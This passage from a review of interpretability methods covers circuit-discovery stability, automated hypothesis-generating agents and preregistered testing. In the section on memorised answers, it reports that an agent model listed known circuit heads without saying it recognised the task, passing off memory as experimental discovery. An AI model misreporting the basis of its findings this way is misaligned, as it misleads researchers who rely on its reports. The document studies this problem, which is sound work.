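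Changing the settings had a larger effect. For IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one combination of settings produced a 9-edge circuit that shared only one edge with a 6-edge reference circuit. However, these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them reveal little about the model.

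Méloux and colleagues separate two explanations for unstable circuits. There may be too little data or too much noise in the scores, which researchers could fix. Or several circuits may fit the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data wouldn't single one out. Researchers can't tell from instability alone which explanation is correct.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that better attribution removes some of the instability. EAP-IG moves from an altered prompt to the original in small steps and measures, at each step, how sensitive the output is to an activation. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in the activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's sensitivity by the change in that step. With two steps, sensitivities g₁ and g₂ and activations a₀, a₁ and a₂, the scores are

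EAP-IG: (a₂ − a₀) × (g₁ + g₂) / 2

CEAP: (a₁ − a₀) × g₁ + (a₂ − a₁) × g₂

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and stays at 1 in the second, while the sensitivity is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation has changed the output by 4, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG gives 2 because it counts half the rise as happening in the second step, when the sensitivity is 0.

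Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from larger datasets and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But differences between prompt templates remained. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the two. Chance would also have reduced the overlap within groups, so it can't explain this pattern. The two groups could still be equivalent circuits of the kind Makou and colleagues describe, because overlap doesn't show whether one group's circuits work on the other's prompts.

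Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also examined whether the circuits for different prompt templates merge in models trained to have few nonzero weights. These circuits did overlap more in sparser models, but on one of the two tasks, their overlap with the other task's circuits increased by a similar amount. The overlap may have grown because sparser models have fewer parts to choose from.

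They are less worried about circuits that score extremely badly on single prompts. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, so it becomes very large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model shifts its preference by 0.05 and the circuit shifts it by 1.05, the faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 1. Such prompts produced most of the worst scores. This doesn't explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the IOI circuit, because they used KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's effect.

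### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that describes how a model performs a task should recur across prompts for the same task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties consistency and specificity, and measures both on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

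For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Their measures were

consistency = average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = (accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit)

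They repeated the analysis with individual neurons instead of whole components, which are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers' blocks of neurons). These are the results with EAP-IG:

| Parts that make up the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are almost the same across prompts and across tasks. For example, ablating the addition circuit harms a model's answers to science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but have little in common from one prompt to the next. SAE features behaved much like neurons in the one model that Li and Subramani tested.

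The high consistency is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components has 23, and more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, they must share at least 18, whatever the prompts are about. Most of these blocks are probably necessary for processing any text.

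Low consistency among neurons is equally hard to interpret. A model may follow the same steps to add 3 and 5 as to add 40 and 12, but use different neurons because different neurons represent those numbers. To show that the steps differ, researchers would need to know what the neurons do.

The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with a different signal passed backwards through the model. For the same task, the component circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If two groups publish circuits for different prompt formats, the differences between those circuits may therefore come from the groups' methods rather than the formats.

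### Circuits for single prompts

Researchers can avoid averaging by finding a circuit for one prompt at a time. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt for comparison. The method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. To find why each head attends to a particular word, it splits the head's input into signals, each of which is one earlier component's output along one direction. It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the circuits average 85 components and 154 edges.

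Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual IOI prompts form clear clusters. In GPT-2 Small, the clusters depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Heads receive different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Given IOI prompts in four languages, the model reused many of the same components, but often with language-specific signals.

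A head in GPT-2 Small can keep its role in the circuit while responding to different information, and a list of heads would not reveal the change. Such a change could explain why all 26 heads of the IOI circuit reappeared when Nainani and colleagues repeated one of the names, even though the three-step algorithm had stopped working. Makou and colleagues found the reverse, since their circuits had different edges but performed the same function.

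The interpretation of the signals is less reliable than the clustering. Franco and colleagues had a language model label each signal from the text that activated it most strongly, then tested the label on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. As with neuron labels, this test can favour a label that fits only the strongest activations. By their criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Their method also explains only why heads attend where they do, which is just part of how a model arrives at an answer.

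### What overlap and transfer can establish

A researcher who has found one circuit on each of two sets of prompts can compare their edges and test each circuit on the other set. The possible results support different conclusions:

| Transfer | Overlap | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both ways | High | A single mechanism is the simplest explanation, but shared components may still carry different signals. |
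| Both ways | Low | The difference in edges is no evidence of different mechanisms. |
| One way | High or low | Several explanations remain possible. |
| Neither way | Low | The mechanisms probably differ, provided that repeated searches on the same prompts give circuits that do transfer. |
| Neither way | High | A few edges outside the overlap may be essential, or the shared components may do different work. |

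Transfer deserves more weight than overlap. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.385 Makou and colleagues found for interchangeable circuits from the same band in their largest model. The studies used different models and methods, so there is no general threshold below which overlap indicates a different mechanism.

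Even two-way transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a single mechanism. If two datasets contain the same mixture of addition and entity binding, each dataset's circuit will work on the other, although the model uses two mechanisms.

One-way transfer was the most common result in Rai and colleagues' study and is the hardest to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. The researchers suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that two different mechanisms may partly overlap. The first explanation seems natural here, since adding three numbers may include adding two.

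Their experiment with mixed tasks suggests that one-way transfer can also occur when the larger dataset's circuit contains two separate mechanisms rather than a more general one. The circuit from the mixed prompts works on addition, but the addition circuit fails on half of the mixed prompts.

A circuit can also transfer better simply because it is larger. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the low-frequency circuits had more edges and included most of those in the high-frequency circuits. Without comparing circuit sizes, a researcher could read the difference as evidence of an extra mechanism for rare words. In the verb-agreement study, where low-frequency circuits weren't consistently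 larger, high-frequency circuits transferred better in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues kept the same share of edges in every circuit, so size is a less likely explanation for their results.

A researcher could narrow down the explanations by testing only the edges that the two circuits share. If the mechanism for two numbers is part of the mechanism for three, the shared edges should be enough to add two numbers. A failure would be harder to interpret. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, even though the circuits were largely interchangeable, because each search had kept different edges from among several that would have worked. The researcher would therefore need to repeat both searches several times and compare the edges that most runs of each search select.

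## Generating hypotheses automatically

A language model can propose dozens of hypotheses in the time a person needs to read a page of examples, and some systems now also run the experiments to test them. This could reduce the bias from seed examples, because a system can search more inputs and evaluate more explanations than a person would. But a person or an algorithm still has to choose the examples the system starts with, and the system can test only the explanations it generates.

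Researchers have tried two ways to generate hypotheses automatically. One uses an agent that looks at some data, proposes hypotheses, tests them with experiments and revises them. The other uses a dataset-wide method that searches thousands of texts for statistical patterns and then turns them into hypotheses.

### MAIA, an early agent

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which used GPT-4V to study neurons in image networks. MAIA often began by retrieving the 15 images in a dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. It then proposed what the images had in common, generated or edited images to test the idea (adding antelope horns to a horse, for example), measured the activations and revised its hypothesis.

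MAIA's seed examples were therefore often the usual top-activating ones. If these left out a second concept, MAIA could still find it, but only by generating that hypothesis without an example. The generated images did help, since MAIA did better with both dataset and generated images than with either kind alone.

To measure the accuracy of MAIA's labels, Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour. Some responded to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others responded to one concept only when another was present. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to a one-pass labelling method's in 73% of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53%.

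Nobody knows the correct labels for real neurons, so the researchers tested how well each label predicted activations on new images. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of these images from the labels that MAIA, the one-pass method and the human experts had given. If all three missed a concept, the test images would probably not show it either.

Shaham and colleagues tried to limit confirmation bias by letting MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments. They still found that MAIA needed human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on small samples.

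### Agents that explain circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of explaining what each component of a known circuit does. A researcher supplies the circuit and 20 prompts for the task. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, starts with measurements from ten of the prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, for which it can write its own prompts. It used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

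On the IOI task, the agent went beyond the original template by replacing giving with talking, and people with a company and its client. Such prompts could show that a component's role is broader than the template suggests.

To see whether this freedom helped, Haklay and colleagues also gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. They compared both systems with published explanations of six circuits and found no consistent advantage for the agent. But they gave no credit for better experiments, and an agent could lose points for discovering a broader role than the published one.

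HYVE, from Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, works on one hypothesis at a time:

1. It receives a circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, then writes code to inspect a component's activations or attention.
2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It writes down which result would support or refute the proposal, then runs an intervention such as ablation or activation patching.
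4. If the result refutes the proposal, HYVE adds the failed idea to its prompt and tries again. Otherwise, it moves to the next component.
5. After studying every component, it sees a list of five role categories for the first time and assigns one to each.

Withholding the categories until the end keeps them from limiting the hypotheses, and recording failed ideas discourages the agent from repeating them. But HYVE designs its own tests and accepts the first hypothesis that passes one. A hypothesis that is too narrow will pass if the test covers only cases that fit it, as "increasing by two" did in Wason's experiment.

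Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they knew what all 163 components did. Using whichever of four language models did best on each measure, HYVE assigned the right category to 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Always guessing the most common category would have been right for 44% of components. HYVE's written descriptions of components were less accurate, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct description earns 0.5.

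The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run and hypotheses the agent never settled, and generating more hypotheses would not fix them. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Agents that search for features or topics

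Both circuit agents need someone to tell them which components to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which can also search for features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the system compares every feature's activations on Spanish prompts with its activations on other prompts. It corrects for the number of features it tests and discards those with small differences. This removes the temptation to pick a striking feature by hand, but the result still depends on which prompts are in each group.

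A second part of the system writes the label. It starts from a user's suggestion, an existing label or a hypothesis based on top-activating examples. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the hypotheses on seven measures, revises them and repeats. If different explanations do about equally well, it reports them all.

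For one feature, the one-pass label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but missed informal French. All four revised labels mentioned informal French and ranked above the one-pass label.

The overall results are less persuasive. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. That rate is lower for features on which the agent stopped early, but these figures alone don't show that revision improves a typical label. The Claude result also covers only 60 features.

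*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that starts from a topic rather than a unit. A person might ask it to improve the safety of language models by studying their mechanisms. The system searches a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, along with papers from other fields, then proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. Another agent checks whether supported conclusions still hold when the method, dataset or model changes, and sends weak ones back for revision.

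In one project, Mechanist studied how models handle a person's false belief. Setting a single attention head in Pythia-1B to zero reduced the model's accuracy on what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Its accuracy on the facts was still 0.71.

The published literature replaces hand-picked inputs as the source of ideas here, so Mechanist may inherit the field's preference for behaviours that are easy to study. Wang, Fang and colleagues measured how varied its ideas were by turning each hypothesis into a list of numbers h and averaging the distance from the centre c:

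diversity = (|h₁ − c| + |h₂ − c| + … + |hₙ − c|) / n

Without the database of AI studies, the hypotheses were less diverse, and their diversity levelled off sooner. But a diverse set of hypotheses can still omit the mechanism that matters, because the diversity formula compares the hypotheses with one another and not with the model.

Agents also take a lot of compute to run. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE with thousands of features, but practical once another method has selected a handful. Haklay and colleagues report 14 tool calls per component, a rate at which 100,000 features would need 1.4 million calls. If an agent examines only a handful of features, what it can discover depends on how those features were selected.

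### Hypotheses from a whole dataset

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces a method that starts with every text in a dataset and looks for what predicts some outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. Its hypotheses are therefore about texts, not a model's mechanisms. A researcher could apply the same idea to a model by using the model's errors as the outcome.

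The method first trains an SAE on numerical summaries of the texts. A regression that sets most coefficients to zero then selects the features that best predict the outcome. For each selected feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. GPT-4o writes three such descriptions, and the method keeps the one that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

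Movva and colleagues derive how much a poor label can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of recall and precision) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the label and without the feature)

Suppose S is 0.30 for a feature, and its label fits 5% of texts with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9. The feature is then active on 0.05 × 0.9/0.8 = 5.6% of texts, so δ is 0.2/0.944 = 0.21, and S for the label is at least 0.09. With a recall of 0.50, the average Huang and colleagues found for neuron labels, the formula gives no useful lower bound. A strong pattern across the dataset can therefore disappear when a model labels the feature from 20 texts.

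Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets and tested them on thousands of texts they had set aside. They required p < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 hypotheses. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. They also generated 100 hypotheses about congressional speeches. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after the researchers accounted for phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party.

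This design covers every text, but other choices still limit what it can find. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that when the SAE was trained on an outside corpus, training it can count as the hypothesis-generation step. If that SAE has no feature for a concept, the concept can't become a hypothesis.

Averaging can also hide patterns, as it does when researchers look for circuits without first sorting their prompts. If a feature raises clicks by ten points on political headlines and lowers them by ten on an equal number of sports headlines, its average effect is zero and the regression will probably drop the feature. The method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) takes such categories into account when selecting features, but the researcher has to know which categories to specify.

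### A closer look at a 90% success rate

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a dataset-wide method to study how a language model changed as it learned the board game Diplomacy. They fed 900 records of its games to a second model, whose SAE had about 262,000 features, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over the first model's training. They didn't examine the first model's own activations.

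A language model labelled the candidates and rated how interesting they were. The researchers dropped those with low ratings and had a language model group the rest into broader hypotheses. One such hypothesis was that the player increasingly adopted the persona of an emperor. For comparison, another language model proposed hypotheses from summaries of the games.

Each hypothesis was tested by giving three language models pairs of short extracts, one from early in training and one from late. The models judged which extract came later, both with and without the hypothesis. The hypothesis passed if it improved their combined accuracy with p < 0.05.

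| Source of hypotheses | Passed | Share | Approximate 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 90% | 74–96% |
| Summaries of games | 3 of 14 | 21% | 8–48% |

The rule doesn't adjust for the number of hypotheses, but only about one of the 29 grouped hypotheses would pass by chance. Combining the judges' answers is a bigger problem, because three judges reading the same pair don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. If a hypothesis corrects a judge's answer on 12 of 50 pairs and makes it wrong on 5, the p-value is about 0.14. Adding two more judges who gave identical answers would lower it to about 0.005 without adding any information. The real judges agreed only partly, so the actual distortion was smaller.

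The sample sizes are also unclear. The table of results gives 50 pairs per hypothesis, but it lists a single feature that raised accuracy by 35 points with p = 0.071. With 50 pairs, a gain that large would always give p < 0.05. It therefore seems that some single features were tested on fewer pairs, which would have made it harder for them to pass.

The choice of extracts matters most. When the hypothesis was that a behaviour increased, the late extract came from text that strongly activated the feature, while the other extract was random. A judge who knew the hypothesis could pick the late extract by recognising the behaviour, even if that behaviour was just as common early in training. The test therefore shows that judges can recognise the behaviour from its description, but not that the behaviour became more common. When Yan and colleagues chose both extracts at random, hypotheses from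 features raised accuracy by an average of only 7 points.

The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language models. In a study with 32 participants, 7 of the 12 hypotheses from features and 1 of the 6 from summaries improved participants' accuracy. The hypothesis that the player switched to foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered participants' accuracy by 28, partly because several of the pairs participants saw contained no foreign language. Three experts had earlier rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful.

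The method still gave the researchers a useful lead. One feature responded to duplicate messages, which earned the player a small reward. When the researchers followed this up, they found that the player had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

A feature can predict a property of a text without the model using that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of feature, each of which needs a different test: those that predict sentiment, those that can steer it, and those the model itself uses to determine it.

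### Memorised answers and incomplete ground truth

An agent can appear to discover a mechanism that it already knows from its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, and it listed specific heads and their roles. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, rarely used the published terms and still made mistakes. It could also guess a plausible algorithm for entity binding, although it didn't acknowledge knowing the published one. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also showed signs of remembering the IOI circuit.

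To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, they mixed each result with a scrambled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed at moderate values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. When the noise was moderate, the agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have recovered the pattern despite the noise.

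Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for judging agents. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label may have suited the IOI prompts, but an agent that rejected the label after looking at other text would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. Scoring agents on agreement with published explanations can reward them for reproducing the bias from the original researchers' seed examples.

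Khan and colleagues avoid both problems in their main test by using artificial models whose components have known roles, and they leave out two IOI tasks that an agent might remember. But the circuits in these models average only two components, so success on them may not carry over to large models. In a trial on an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, HYVE correctly explained 8 of 10 components with Claude and 6 with GPT-5.4, which also got three partly right. This trial again used a published analysis as the standard.

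Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks, then separately those that determine what it passes on, and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. A head's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

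where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The test can identify a poor grouping, but it doesn't check whether a group's description is right. It also used only 40 prompts from each task, so two heads that behave alike on those prompts but differently elsewhere would seem interchangeable.

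### Shared blind spots

An agent that writes its own tests may never consider an input that would refute its hypothesis. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this problem by giving language models rule-discovery tasks like Wason's, in which the model chooses what to test.

Telling a model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis doesn't always make it more accurate. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this instruction on agents that answered questions by searching for documents. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for a Qwen model and 30 for a GLM model. A MiniMax model opened counterevidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. These agents weren't doing interpretability research, but the results show that an agent has to both find counterevidence and use it well.

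The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) saves strategies from successful revisions and reuses them on later features. This should save effort, but if a strategy misses weak activations on one feature, reusing it could repeat the mistake on thousands of others.

### Better labels and missed mechanisms

All these systems still depend on someone's choice of inputs, components or topic:

| System | Where it starts | Hypotheses | How it can meet counterexamples |
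|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Often the 15 strongest images | Revised after each experiment | It generates and edits images |
| Agent of Haklay and colleagues | A known circuit and 20 prompts | 3–5 per round | It writes new prompts |
| HYVE | A known circuit and five examples | One at a time | It tests and records failed ideas |
| InterpAgent | A request, a label or top-activating examples | Several in competition | It writes 12 similar texts that should not activate the feature |
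| Mechanist | A person's topic and published studies | Ten per topic in its evaluation | It changes the method, data or model |
| Method of Movva and colleagues | A whole dataset and a chosen outcome | 20 per dataset | It compares weakly activating texts and uses new data |
| Method of Yan and colleagues | 900 game records and an existing SAE | 63 in the main test | Judges compare matching extracts with random ones |

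None of these studies measures what share of a real model's mechanisms its system misses. Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both give their agents the circuit, so the agents can't overlook a component, though they may misdescribe it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare labels for features they have already selected. Wang, Fang and colleagues measure the quality and variety of ideas and how reliably Mechanist reproduces 16 published findings.

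The closest measurement comes from Movva and colleagues, who created an outcome that depended on five known topics and checked which ones their method recovered. On Wikipedia articles, it recovered two exactly. The other three hypotheses were too broad or too narrow, such as one about roads in New York State when the topic covered the whole Northeast. But the researchers told the method how many topics to find and used the five most common ones, which together made up 15% of the articles. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare topics, which a small set of seed examples is most likely to miss.

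Researchers could use the artificial models that Khan and colleagues used to test directly whether the agent finds mechanisms that are rarely active. They could build in a mechanism that operates on only 1% of inputs, withhold its circuit from the agent and count how often the agent finds it.

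## Held-out and preregistered tests

Researchers need to test a hypothesis on inputs that weren't used to form it, whether it came from a person or an agent. They can hold back some of their own examples, draw test inputs from a wider population, or preregister the test and run it only once. These safeguards correct different errors, so a study can use one of them well and still reach a wrong conclusion.

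### What each safeguard corrects

A researcher who has written 400 prompts from one template might find a circuit with 300 of them and test it on the other 100. This guards against circular analysis, because a pattern that fitted the first 300 prompts by chance probably won't fit the rest. It doesn't test the circuit on any kind of prompt the template leaves out. All 15 templates for the IOI circuit joined the two names with "and", so more held-out prompts from those templates couldn't have shown how much the circuit relies on that word.

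To find such gaps, researchers need test inputs from a wider population, ideally the one their conclusion is about. For IOI, they might search a large collection of web text for every sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. These inputs can reveal cases the seed examples missed and labels that are too narrow. But a hypothesis may fail on inputs it was never meant to cover, so researchers have to say in advance where it should apply.

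Both kinds of test set become unreliable if the researcher keeps reusing them. Testing 20 versions of a label on the same held-out cases and reporting only the best score inflates that score, just as reporting the best of many units does.

Preregistration prevents this if the researcher records the hypothesis, data and analysis beforehand and opens the test data only once. It also stops the researcher from lowering the pass mark, switching to a more favorable score or dropping unfavorable cases after seeing the results. But a preregistered test can still be too narrow. If a researcher preregistered a test of the label "legal text" on several hundred new legal texts, the label would pass even though the hypothetical unit also fires on dates.

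### A protocol for one label

A better test of that label would combine all three safeguards. Suppose the researcher has a new corpus of 10 million texts in which the unit again fires on 1% of texts, a tenth of them legal and the rest containing dates. The protocol could run as follows:

1. **State the scope.** The researcher writes down that the unit fires on legal texts and on nothing else, in any English text, and that every activation above zero counts. A claim about activations above 7 would be a different one, and much closer to the truth, because nearly all texts that activate the unit that strongly are legal.
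2. **Define the population and its strata.** The population is the whole corpus. The strata are parts of it that might behave differently, such as web pages, news and computer code, and the researcher samples at random within each.
3. **Fix the metric, threshold and baseline.** The researcher chooses recall and precision, and requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each to be above 80%. The baseline is a simpler rival label, such as "formal English", which "legal text" has to beat.
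4. **Seal the data.** A colleague draws the test texts and keeps them. The researcher publishes the plan with a hash of the data file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. **Test once.** The researcher runs the planned analysis and reports the result, whatever it is.

The number of test cases depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the researcher needs

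n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

random cases. The worst case is p = 0.5, and with a margin of 5 points the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 384.2, or 385 cases. The size of a large corpus makes almost no difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

A random sample of 385 texts from the whole corpus would contain only about four that activate the unit, so the researcher needs 385 texts that activate it, to measure recall, and another 385 that fit the label, to measure precision. Precision would be perfect, but recall would be about 10%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 13%, so the label "legal text" would fail. The researcher could then propose "legal texts and texts with dates", but would need a new sealed sample to test it, having used the old one to revise the label.

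An estimate for a single stratum needs its own 385 cases. To get the overall figure, the researcher weights each stratum's result by its share of the population. Suppose 90% of the texts that activate a unit are web pages and 10% are code. If a label has a recall of 0.9 on the web pages and 0.3 on the code, its overall recall is 0.84. The label would do well overall despite its low recall on code, so the researcher should state in the plan whether it has to pass in every stratum.

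A random sample of 385 inputs will usually miss a mechanism that operates on only 0.1% of all inputs, so a researcher who suspects such a mechanism has to sample separately from the inputs where they expect it to operate.

### A preregistered study of fluid flow

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, followed a protocol much like this in three studies of small networks trained on simulations of swirling two-dimensional flow. The question was whether such networks organise their internal activations around physical quantities, such as enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid is rotating overall. These were the main predictions:

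| Study | Prediction | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network trained to predict the flow represents fluid quantities better than an untrained one | Three criteria | Failed all three |
| 2 | Networks that redraw the flow make enstrophy prominent in their activations | Correlation of at least 0.70, and 0.25 above an untrained network, for two types of network | Held: 0.86 and 0.80, against 0.38 |
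| 2 | A training penalty that spreads information out makes enstrophy less prominent | Drop of at least 0.20 for both types | Failed: 0.34 and 0.15 |
| 3 | A new design has one direction that controls the flow's strength and another that controls its pattern | Both in at least 4 of 5 training runs | Fell short: 3 of 5 |
| 3 | Networks without the key part of the design, or without training, lack the pattern control | At most 1 of 3 runs, and none | Held: none in either |

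The verdicts, based on rules fixed in advance, were "not supported" for Study 1 and "partially supported" for the other two studies. Two secondary predictions in Study 2 also held.

In Study 1, three of five quantities, the required number, became much easier to read from the activations. But one of the three also had to be the share of the area dominated by rotation, and that share was not among them. Without this requirement, the verdict would have been "partially supported". The looser rule would also have passed a network trained on made-up, non-physical motion and another that saw only single frames, so passing it would have been poor evidence that the main network had learned physics.

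Study 2 shows that holding out data isn't always enough. Modgil formed the hypotheses on one set of trained networks, then tested them on new networks trained from different random starting weights. The drop in prominence was 0.15 in the new networks, too small to pass. On the same sealed data, the drop would have been 0.26 in the original networks, which would have passed. The hypothesis had partly come from quirks of the original networks, and new flow data alone would not have exposed this.

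After Study 3, Modgil noticed that a second method of finding the pattern control also worked in three of five runs, but not the same three. At least one of the two methods worked in every run. Modgil reported this as a post hoc finding and did not change the verdict, because accepting either method would have given each run two chances to pass.

For Studies 2 and 3, the software would not open the test data unless the preregistration was on file and unmodified, and Modgil recorded a hash of every network beforehand. Study 1 had no such lock, only a rule that the data be used once. It was also the only study whose preregistration was amended, seven minutes after the original and before any evaluation. The amendment changed a rule about networks whose activations collapse to a constant, so that it applied only to the types of training in which that can happen.

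Preregistration could not fix weaknesses in the design. The penalty in Study 2 also made the networks 20 to 25 times worse at redrawing the flow, which may explain some of the lost prominence. With only five training runs, a result of 3 out of 5 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. All the data came from one simulator, and Modgil doesn't claim that the results apply to other kinds of flow or to larger networks. But this kind of rigour can take little compute, since all three studies, including the exploration between them, took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card.

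### How common preregistration is

Preregistration seems rare in interpretability, though there is no reliable count. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI conferences and journals don't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

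In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied what happens inside language models when they write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, directions and pass marks, then tested their predictions on 2,253 new ones. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they also reported the six that did not. In Llama 3.3 70B, removing a single direction from the activations reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out calculus problems. In Phi-4, the signs came from equally late layers, but the same intervention reversed almost none.

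The contrast between the models is more convincing because Agarwal and colleagues fixed the procedure before seeing the test cases. But the new cases, like the old ones, were generated determinant and integral problems, so they provide little evidence about sign errors in other mathematics.

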